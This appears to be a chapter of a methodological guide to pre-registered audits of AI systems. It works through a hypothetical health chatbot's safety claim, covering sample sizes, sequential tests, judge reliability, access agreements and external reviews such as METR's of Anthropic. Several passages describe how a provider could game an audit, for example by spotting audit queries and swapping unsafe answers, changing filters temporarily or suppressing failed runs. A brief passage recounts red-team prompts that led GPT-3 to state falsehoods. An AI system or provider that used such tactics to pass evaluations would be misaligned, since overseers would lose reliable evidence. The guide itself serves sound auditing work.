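If the chatbot passes with three unsafe answers, all about liquid paracetamol for children, the auditor should report this pattern. But an auditor who checks 20 groups of medicines, each with a 5% chance of looking bad through luck alone, will find at least one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20, if the groups are independent). The report should therefore call the finding exploratory, and the auditor can test it by registering a second audit with new questions about children's medicines.

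The boundary between confirmatory and exploratory findings can be unclear in research. A scientist who sees a surprising result may find an old paper that predicted it and present that prediction as the study's starting point. An audit can avoid this by treating anything outside the registered protocol as exploratory, even if someone had predicted it elsewhere.

### When testing cannot follow a script

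In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. Each new prompt builds on the last answer, so testers can't write those prompts in advance, and a fixed script would waste their skill. Even Carro and colleagues say their protocol is not well suited to purely exploratory analyses.

Researchers in natural language processing had a similar argument some years ago. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed registration for the field. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Socart, the skeptic, cites a study of how a language model carries knowledge from one language to another, and argues that its researchers could hardly have foreseen which differences between languages would matter. Socart also worries that registration will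 become a badge of honor and push students towards safe, predictable work. Zeny answers that researchers need not register exploratory work and can revise their plans.

Socart replies, with good reason, that plans lose their value if researchers revise them too often. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices affect rankings, the researchers logged 147 amendments. They disclosed those that affected a hypothesis at the point of use and kept every negative result. Readers can follow such a record, but they have to check which changes came after the relevant results.

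Socart also objects that researchers can explore the data first and then register only the hypothesis the data supported. Registering before data collection would prevent this, but most language research at the time reused existing datasets. Audits mostly avoid this problem because they collect new answers.

Søgaard and colleagues end by proposing a compromise that would require registration only for confirmatory research in areas where errors have serious consequences. They name medical decision support as one such area, so a test of the health chatbot's 1% claim would plausibly qualify. They worry less about other research, partly because open publication lets others correct mistakes quickly. That argument is weaker for audits of private systems, which outsiders may be unable to repeat once the provider has changed the model.

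Red-teamers can pre-register their search procedure without pre-registering the prompts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) does this for AI agents that carry out research. Its protocol fixes the agent's tools, its budget, and the rules for stopping and for selecting a result, but lets the agent search freely within these limits. Every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it never finishes, so abandoning a bad run and starting again reduces the allowance further.

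For the health chatbot, three pharmacists might register a limit of 2,000 messages over two weeks. They would count a success if both scorers judged an answer capable of causing serious harm and a similar answer appeared in at least two of ten new draws from the same conversation. They would also have to report every attempt.

If the pharmacists find a harmful answer that recurs, registration adds little, because the transcripts already show that the failure is possible. Registration matters much more if they find nothing. Without a registered budget and a duty to report every attempt, readers could not tell whether this was the only search or the only one of ten that found no failure. Even with both safeguards, the result shows only that these testers did not find a failure with this much effort. Similarly, 12 harmful answers in 2,000 messages would not mean that ordinary users face a 0.6%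 risk, since the testers were trying to cause harm.

A registered success criterion can also be badly chosen. To show that their template can be used for red-teaming, Carro and colleagues applied it to an earlier study in which researchers trained a program to write prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods. When the training was based on human labels, the share of false statements rose from 30% for ordinary prompts to 74%. In a second version, ChatGPT supplied the labels, and a classifier trained on them rated 76% of the outputs false. But these outputs were mostly toxic text or code-like nonsense, with no apparent tendency to be false. A team that had registered the classifier's score as its criterion would have reported a success, so the criterion needs a human check.

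The example is weaker evidence that such a plan can be written before a study, because Carro and colleagues wrote it after the study was finished, and its assumed starting rate of 30% and target of 70% are close to the published results. The original researchers also found that their program had settled mainly on prompts about American politics and Russia, which the plan did not provide for. The pharmacists may likewise discover a kind of harm that their criterion leaves out, such as a chatbot inventing a prescription. They should report it as exploratory and register a new test to measure how often it happens.

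## Choosing the number of outputs and the pass rule

The health chatbot's protocol provisionally requires 300 answers, of which at most 3 may be unsafe. To replace these numbers, the auditor has to decide how often the audit may pass a bad chatbot or fail a good one, and then calculate how many answers that requires.

### When no answer is unsafe

Suppose every answer in the sample is safe. The chatbot's true unsafe rate could still be above zero, so the auditor works out which rates would make such a clean sample improbable. If the rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1%, this chance drops to 5% or less when

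0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

So the auditor needs 299 clean answers to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The 95% confidence means that a chatbot with a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample of this size at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular chatbot's rate is below 1%.

The upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 6% after 50 clean answers and about 0.1% after 3,000. A provider who claimed a rate of one unsafe answer in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean answers to support the claim.

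### When some answers are unsafe

If k of the n answers are unsafe, the auditor looks for the rate p at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

C(n, 0) p^0 (1 − p)^n + … + C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

The solution is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound. With 300 answers, the bound is 1.0% if none are unsafe, 1.6% if one is, 2.1% if two are and 2.6% if three are. A chatbot with three unsafe answers would pass under the provisional rule, although the evidence shows only that its rate of unsafe answers is below 2.6%.

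An auditor who wants to allow some unsafe answers and still show that the unsafe rate is below 1% needs a larger sample: 473 answers to allow one unsafe answer, 628 to allow two and 773 to allow three.

### How often good and bad chatbots pass

The table gives the probability that chatbots with different true rates pass under four rules.

| Pass rule | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
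|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 unsafe in 300 | over 99.9% | 93% | 65% | 15% |
| None unsafe in 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| At most 3 unsafe in 773 | 99% | 46% | 5% | 0.01% |
| At most 12 unsafe in 1,950 | over 99.9% | 82% | 5% | under 0.01% |

Requiring 299 clean answers protects the public well, but it fails a chatbot whose true rate of bad answers is half the claimed rate almost four times out of five. A test with 1,950 answers passes the same chatbot 82% of the time and protects the public just as well.

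A quick formula gives the approximate sample size. To limit the chance of passing to 5% at a rate p₀, and to reach an 80% chance of passing at a better rate p₁, the auditor needs about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 1,990 outputs, close to the 1,950 in the table. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so it takes a very large sample to show that a chatbot is slightly better than its claim.

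An auditor using these rules presumes that the chatbot breaks the claim until the evidence shows otherwise. An auditor could instead presume that the claim is true, and fail the chatbot only if that many unsafe answers would be improbable at a rate of 1%. With 300 answers, the auditor would then fail it for seven or more unsafe ones. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% gives that many only about 3% of the time, but one with a true rate of 2% would still pass 61% of the time. A pass therefore means only that the audit did not refute the claim, and reporting the claim as "upheld" overstates the result. The provisional rule is a poor version of either test, because it fails 35% of chatbots that only just meet the claim and passes 15% of those with twice the claimed rate.

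The health chatbot's auditor intends to say that the claim is upheld, so chooses a sample of 1,950 answers and a pass rule of at most 12 unsafe ones. If scoring takes three minutes per answer, each pharmacist will spend nearly 100 hours on it. An auditor who can't arrange that much scoring can register a smaller sample, as long as the report also states the probability that a good chatbot would have failed.

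### Repeated draws of the same prompt

All these calculations assume independent answers. One answer to each of 1,950 randomly selected questions meets that assumption, even if some questions are much harder than others. Five answers to each of 390 questions violate it, because a question that has produced one unsafe answer is more likely than the others to produce another. The later answers to a question therefore partly repeat the information in the first. In the extreme case, 299 safe answers to a single question about ibuprofen are evidence only about that question.

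*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, gives the formula. If an evaluator collects N answers by drawing k for each prompt, the estimated rate has variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. It equals the variance of the prompts' individual rates divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate and 1 if each prompt always gives the same outcome. The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is known as the design effect, and dividing N by it gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

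Suppose the auditor draws five answers to each of 600 questions, and ρ is 0.5. This value is plausible because ρ is 0.49 in the earlier example, where 4% of questions cause all the failures and each fails half the time. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If none is unsafe, the upper bound is about 0.3%, while an auditor who ignored the clustering would report 0.1%. Drawing more answers per question would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of draws from 600 questions carries no more information than 1,200 independent answers.

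The correlation varies between models. *How Low Can You Go* estimated it for ten small models solving mathematics problems, with four attempts at each problem. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.67, so the four attempts were equivalent to 3.7 independent ones at the lowest correlation and 1.3 at the highest. The lowest values came from models that solved only 1% to 3% of the problems. Unsafe answers are also rare, but they may cluster on a few difficult questions. An auditor who plans repeated draws should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot.

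Different prompts can be related too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Its 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. An auditor who writes ten versions of each dose question, changing only the patient's age, creates the same problem.

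### When to add prompts and when to add draws

The protocol asks each question once, which is the best choice as long as new prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

Extra draws become useful when prompts run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper therefore recommends using all available questions before adding new wordings of the prompt.

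An auditor who compares a chatbot before and after an update needs to calculate how many questions to ask, and how many times to ask each one, to detect a difference of a given size. Miller gives the example of a 198-question test comparing two models. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, the difference has to be at least 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question from each model, but only 7.5 points with ten. For a new test, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, under favorable assumptions that include no random variation in the answers.

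Extra draws can also save money when prompts are expensive to prepare, for example because experts have to agree on a reference answer. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as drawing and scoring one answer, the best number of draws per prompt is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For c = 9 and ρ = 0.5, that is three. The health chatbot's questions are already in the archive, so one draw per question is still best.

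Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the variation, because this changes the system being measured and may not reduce the variance. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, which triples the variance between questions. With one draw per question, the total variance stays the same, and extra draws can no longer reduce it.

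### Looking at the results early

Auditors often have good reasons to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that running 200 tasks of 1,000 questions each five times takes a million queries for a single model. For the health chatbot, the main constraint is the pharmacists' time.

However, each extra check gives the chatbot another chance to pass by luck, as in the earlier example with checks at 100, 200 and 300 answers. The exact bound does not prevent this. Suppose the auditor watches the count and passes the chatbot as soon as the exact bound falls below 1%. That can happen at 299 answers with none unsafe, at 473 with one, at 628 with two or at 773 with three. Each check alone would pass a chatbot whose true unsafe rate is 1% about 5% of the time, but the four together would pass it about 11% of the time, and more often if the auditor continues.

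The error grows much larger when researchers check the results more often. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial in which the treatment had no effect. The simulated researchers calculated a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. If they stopped at the first value below 0.05, they found a false effect in 37.6% of trials. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* notes that a false result is eventually certain if there is no limit on the number of checks. A reader can't tell from the p-value that researchers stopped this way. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) mentions that a scientist might wait for 0.04 to avoid seeming to have stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05.

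One solution is to register a few looks and divide the permitted error among them. An auditor who allows two looks with an error of 2.5% each can pass the chatbot at the first look after 368 clean answers. With a single look and an error of 5%, 299 would be enough, so allowing a second look adds 69 answers to the first.

Another is to use an e-value, the running measure of evidence described earlier. The auditor could start it at 1 and update it after every answer:

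- For a safe answer, multiply by 0.995/0.99, which is about 1.005.
- For an unsafe answer, multiply by 0.005/0.01, which is one half.

Each factor is the probability of the observed outcome if the rate of unsafe answers is 0.5%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. If the chatbot's true rate is 1%, the factor averages exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, it averages less. The auditor can therefore pass the chatbot once the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true rate is 1% or higher. This takes 595 answers if all of them are clean, and each unsafe answer adds about 138 more.

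The saving depends on the chatbot's rate of unsafe answers. At 0.1%, it would pass after about 690 answers on average, roughly a third of the fixed sample. At 0.5%, it would need about 1,940 on average and sometimes far more, so the auditor should also register a maximum number of answers and say what happens if the test reaches it. A second e-value can end the audit early when a chatbot is failing. If the auditor doubles this e-value for each unsafe answer and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 for each safe one, a chatbot with a 2% rate will fail after about 770 answers on average.

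With an e-value, the auditor can choose when to stop but has to fix the factors in advance. The rate of 0.5% in the example is a bet on how good the chatbot is. An auditor who bet on 0.1% could pass the chatbot after 332 clean answers, but each unsafe answer would add about 254 to that number. Choosing the bet after seeing the answers would make the error rate meaningless. The answers also have to be independent. If a question has just produced a safe answer, a second answer to the same question is likely to be safe too, and the e-value will grow too fast.

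A confidence sequence applies the same idea to a range of rates. The auditor computes an e-value against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose e-values have stayed below 20. With the resulting 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that the range includes the true rate at every point in the audit, so the auditor can stop when the range is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, contrast this with an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. They also tested methods that use earlier results to choose the next question, and found that choosing at random was sometimes better.

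Tests that adapt their questions can find a large failure very quickly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* applied e-values to a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but 58% of the time in the worst of 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than most of the fixed methods. In another experiment, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 observations. A sample that small can't settle a claim about a 1% average, and deliberately choosing hard cases doesn't give an estimate of the average.

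For the health chatbot, the auditor keeps the fixed sample of 1,950 answers. This allows the pharmacists to start scoring after all the answers are in, and a chatbot that gives unsafe answers at a rate of 0.5% has a better chance of passing than under an e-value test with the same maximum. The chatbot fails once the pharmacists find a 13th unsafe answer, but they should still score the rest, because stopping there would make the published rate too high.

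### A registered study that failed its own tests

The calculations also assume that the auditor can measure each answer reliably. In the study of language models as judges mentioned earlier, Zhu and Zhang wanted to test whether a model can predict from an unfinished solution if the final answer will be correct. They fixed their thresholds before finding out whether their measurements could meet them. Both of their registered campaigns failed the preliminary checks, so they couldn't test the question.

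In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The researchers gave a second model, Qwen3.7-plus, part or all of a solution and had it answer A or B to label the solution correct or incorrect. They converted the probabilities of the two labels into a score. An early version failed because swapping the meanings of A and B tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, so they asked each question twice, once with each meaning, and averaged the results.

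They then repeated 10% of the measurements. Scores typically changed by 0.007, within the 0.03 they had allowed. But they had also required the rankings of the four solutions to agree at 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median agreement was 0.40. The solutions were almost tied, with the smallest gap between two scores in a group typically about 0.0000000003, so a tiny change could reorder them.

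More data would not have fixed this. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that used 748,000 queries and averaged up to 500 yes-or-no judgments per measurement. It passed in none of 500 simulations, so by the rule of three, its chance of passing was below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

In the second campaign, the model ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. This was the next-day test described earlier, in which 78 of 100 repeated requests gave identical rankings instead of the required 99. The same replays look very different under other metrics:

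| What has to stay the same | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The entire ranking | 78% |
| The top candidate | 95% |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 98.6% |

If two neighbors in a ranking of ten candidates swap places, the entire ranking counts as changed, but only one of its 45 pairs has changed. A researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could have called the model either unstable or almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had registered the entire ranking as their metric, so they reported a failure. They recommend choosing the metric that matches how people will use the result. If users only need the top candidate, the test should check only whether that candidate stays the same.

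The study's 52,988 request attempts are not its sample size. The decisive results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replays.

### What the follow-up tests found

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the model had changed overnight. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting had made no difference. Five more days gave almost the same result (81.5% and 81.0%), although agreement on the least stable day was only 78%.

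Changing the provider did not solve the problem either. In 4,000 requests to four providers, the median same-day agreement was 74% for Mistral, 77.5% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. A likely cause is that providers process requests from many customers in batches, and batch size can slightly alter the calculations.

The researchers also ran a model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result for any batch size. When the server was quiet, 98.7% of the rankings agreed. When it was handling eight other streams of requests, agreement fell to 89.3%, close to the best of the commercial providers. These figures leave out malformed replies. The registered rule counted those as disagreements, which lowers the figures to 92.8% and 83.0%. Heavy load can produce this much instability, but the test doesn't show that it caused the instability at the providers.

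In a final test, Qwen3.7-plus ranked one correct solution against nine with deliberate mistakes. The correct one came out ahead 76% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the mistake. But the type of mistake affected the ranking more than its size did, so a low rank did not mean a large error.

From these results, Zhu and Zhang derive three levels of snapshot identity, which describe how precisely an evaluator knows which model gave the answers:

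| Level | What the evaluator can identify | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model's name | The endpoint's behavior during the test |
| L1 | A fixed version or deployment specified by the provider | The same weights, though answers may still vary |
| L2 | The exact weights, software and type of hardware, on a server the evaluator controls | More repeatable answers, if the evaluator has checked them under realistic load |

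The health chatbot's website is at L0 at best, since the provider may not even name the model. A pass therefore applies only to the chatbot as it behaved during the five days of the audit. Later sections cover tests that can identify the model more precisely.

### Piloting the measurement before fixing the threshold

Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the noise in a pilot before setting a threshold, then simulating how often the proposed threshold would be met. A sound measuring instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 requests, 2% of the study's volume, would have shown that both thresholds were impossible to meet.

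The evidence for this rule is narrow despite the number of requests. The near-ties arose from the researchers' task design, because 78% of the solutions were correct and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions to compare. Judges that compare clearly different answers may be much more stable. The detailed analysis covers one judge model and one type of arithmetic problem, and the test on the researchers' own server used one model. The researchers also disclose that they settled part of the second campaign's plan after seeing two early results, although they had set the 99% threshold before the replays. The experiments did not measure how often a chatbot's advice changes from safe to unsafe.

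The rule still applies to the health chatbot, where the measuring instrument is the team of pharmacists. Suppose they wrongly mark 0.5% of safe answers as unsafe. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers 0.5% of the time will then appear to have a rate of about 1%, and its chance of passing will fall from 82% to about 5%. If they instead miss half of the unsafe answers, a chatbot with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 0.5% and will pass 82% of the time.

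The protocol's 40-question pilot was too small to reveal either problem. To show with 95% confidence that the pharmacists wrongly mark fewer than 0.5% of safe answers, the auditor would need them to score about 600 known safe answers without a mistake. The pilot should also include known unsafe answers, to show how many the pharmacists miss. If they make too many errors, the auditor can revise the scoring instructions and run another pilot, but only before registration.

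## Agreeing on access and on the right to publish

The health chatbot's auditor now has a protocol, a sample size and a pass rule, but the provider can still block the queries or object to the report. So before registering the protocol, the auditor has to settle how to access the chatbot and who decides what gets published.

### Four ways to query the system

An auditor can query a system as an ordinary customer, through an interface the provider opens to approved researchers, or through an endpoint set up for the audit. The provider can also run the tests itself and give the auditor the results.

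| Route | What the provider sees | What it can limit, alter or withdraw | What the auditor can still verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account or public website | Every question and answer, but not that they belong to an audit, unless the pattern is unusual | The number of queries, the account, and the system itself for all users | What a user would have received at that time |
| Research interface | Who the researcher is and what they ask | Who gets access, and which data or functions they can use | What the interface returned, and whether the public product gives similar results |
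| Audit endpoint | Every audit query, labeled as such | Everything about the endpoint, including which model answers | How the endpoint behaved |
| Tests run by the provider | Everything, including runs that nobody else hears of | The questions, runs, exclusions and scoring | Whether the files match the published figure, and whether the scoring was fair |

The chatbot's protocol uses the public website, which comes closest to a user's experience. But it calls for 1,950 questions in five days, or 390 a day, far more than any ordinary visitor would ask. Sending them all from one connection could trigger an automatic limit or alert the provider's staff. The auditor can spread them over several connections, though the website's terms may forbid that.

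A research interface can offer data that customers never see, but the provider learns who is asking and about what. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives the example of Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators and researchers search for fraudulent advertisements by keyword. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. As a result, the regulators' searches no longer showed how many other scam ads remained.

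With a special endpoint, the auditor can ask for a fixed version of the model and a high query limit, but the provider knows that every query on it comes from the audit. If the chatbot's true unsafe rate is 2%, a sample of 1,950 answers will contain about 39 unsafe ones, and the pass rule allows 12. The provider could turn this failure into a pass by replacing only 27 answers, or 1.4% of the total. Cryptographic methods can hide which queries count, but an auditor without them should send some of the same questions through the public website and compare the answers.

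When the provider runs the tests, an outsider can still check the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this a confirmatory assessment, in which the assessor examines how the developer carried out its tests and whether they support its conclusions. Such checks can find errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response in an internal survey as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

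A confirmatory assessor cannot discover a run that the provider never disclosed. The chatbot's auditor therefore collects the answers through the public website and asks the provider for a written agreement about everything else. The provider will learn from the agreement that an audit is coming, but the agreement can leave out the dates and the questions.

### Testing without the provider's consent

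An auditor who can't get an agreement may still test a public product, at some risk. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which recorded the ads they saw. Facebook said the project broke its rules and endangered users' privacy.

In the United States, the legal risk to researchers has shrunk since courts began to read the main anti-hacking law more narrowly. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who broke websites' terms of service to look for discrimination would not be committing a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and it can close an account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to take legal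 action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for research done in good faith and under rules for reporting flaws.

The second promise matters more to the health chatbot's auditor. The auditor is unlikely to be sued for asking about doses, but a ban on the third day would leave the audit unfinished and without a verdict.

### Terms to settle before registration

The auditor asks the provider to agree to the following terms.

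| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Same system | The auditor gets the same model, instructions and filters as the public. The provider makes no special rule for the auditor's queries. |
| Notice of changes | The provider keeps a dated list of all changes to the chatbot during the audit period, including temporary ones. The auditor receives it after sampling and publishes it with the result. |
| Query limits | The auditor may send questions automatically and from several connections. |
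| Provider's logs | After sampling, the auditor names the connections used. The provider then supplies its own record of every request from them. |
| Deletion | Both sides keep all questions, answers, logs and scores for five years. If the law requires either side to delete personal details, it records what it deleted and when. |
| Redactions | Within 14 days of seeing the report, the provider may ask the auditor to remove personal data or instructions for defeating a safety filter. It may not remove a count, the verdict or the notice that something is missing. A lawyer chosen in advance settles disputes. |
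| Publication | The auditor publishes the result whatever it is, even if the audit is incomplete. The provider may add a comment but cannot delay the report. |
| Protection | The provider will not sue the auditor or block access because of queries that follow the protocol. |

The auditor and the provider have to sign the agreement before sampling begins, because a provider that knows it has failed has a strong reason to bargain over the wording. The auditor should deposit the agreement alongside the protocol, so that readers can see what the provider was entitled to do.

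A right to veto reports has the same effect as publishing the best of several runs. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing this audit. If its provider could commission ten such audits and suppress the failures, it would have at least one pass to publish about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), even if all ten auditors did honest work.

The provider's logs are a useful check on the auditor's ledger. A request that appears in the provider's log but not in the ledger may be a draw the auditor dropped. If an answer differs between the two records, the provider and the auditor both need to explain the difference.

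The agreement should identify the logs by system and date, since the response to a request for "all relevant records" depends on how well the provider searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found three. While assembling material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. A much broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The omission appears to have been an honest mistake, but an outsider given only the first search's results could not have detected it.

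Some evaluators want the provider to keep no logs, because a company that stores the test questions could train its next model on them. This makes sense for a secret test that the evaluator plans to reuse. The chatbot's auditor will use each question only once, so having the provider's logs as a second record matters more than keeping the questions secret.

### The 2020 election studies

The best-known trial of pre-registration under a provider's control took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Facebook, now Meta, invited outside academics to study how the platforms affected users' political attitudes. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team, which took no payment from the company.

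The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The lead academics had the final say over the content of the papers, and Meta could not veto publication, although it could review drafts for breaches of privacy or of its legal obligations. But Meta held the raw data, and its employees ran the analyses.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. For one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months they found no significant effect on political polarization. The users with the newest-first feed had seen more content from untrustworthy sources than the control group. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented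 the four papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarization.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the arrangement as a model. The academics had depended on Meta's staff to explain what data existed and how the company's systems worked, so they could not know what they had failed to ask for.

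A year later, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a problem of this kind in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). After the vote, Facebook had made emergency changes to its feed algorithm to limit false claims about election fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw, which made the newest-first feed look worse by comparison. Because the experiment had partly measured a temporary version of the algorithm, readers could have concluded from it that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

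Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already warned that the results might have been different at another time. The changes were also public, since Facebook had announced temporary measures against election misinformation while the votes were still being counted. Godinot and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they cite the study as a case of an algorithm that changed "without notice". But a general warning about timing is a poor substitute for telling readers that the company had altered one side of the comparison. The criticism is strongest for the finding about untrustworthy sources, and it does not show that the finding about polarization was wrong.

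In this case, registration limited the researchers' freedom to pick a hypothesis after seeing the results, as intended, but it could not keep the feed constant. A health chatbot's provider could likewise tighten its dose filter during the audit and relax it afterwards. The auditor would then report a rate that was accurate for the audit period but no longer applied. The agreement therefore requires a list of changes, including temporary ones.

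### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can report after seeing evidence that the public can't. They concern broad judgments about risk, which have no simple pass rule. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Anthropic's next general risk report, in February 2026, relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

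In October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that the company's models might act against human intentions. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

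Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but not check it against the underlying data.

Anthropic did not use its veto, but readers know this only because METR published the terms. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. The terms soon improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto. The October review came out five days after Anthropic's announcement, but its authors had taken it on before the announcement and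 did not have this access. They expected different terms for future work.

METR published two further documents on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

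Anthropic used this right extensively. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

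METR could still state its central finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. But it also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers cannot check whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

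The other November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the company's public argument with a private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes where the two versions differ. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2.

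On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report, including the missing evidence. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's letter, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep material from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

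### When withholding is justified

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter auditing, also accept that many details relevant to safety are properly confidential. Privacy law also limits access. Cen and Alur point out that even European regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

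An evaluator can also leak what it learns. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, but a company that gives outsiders employee-like access has to consider the possibility of a leak.

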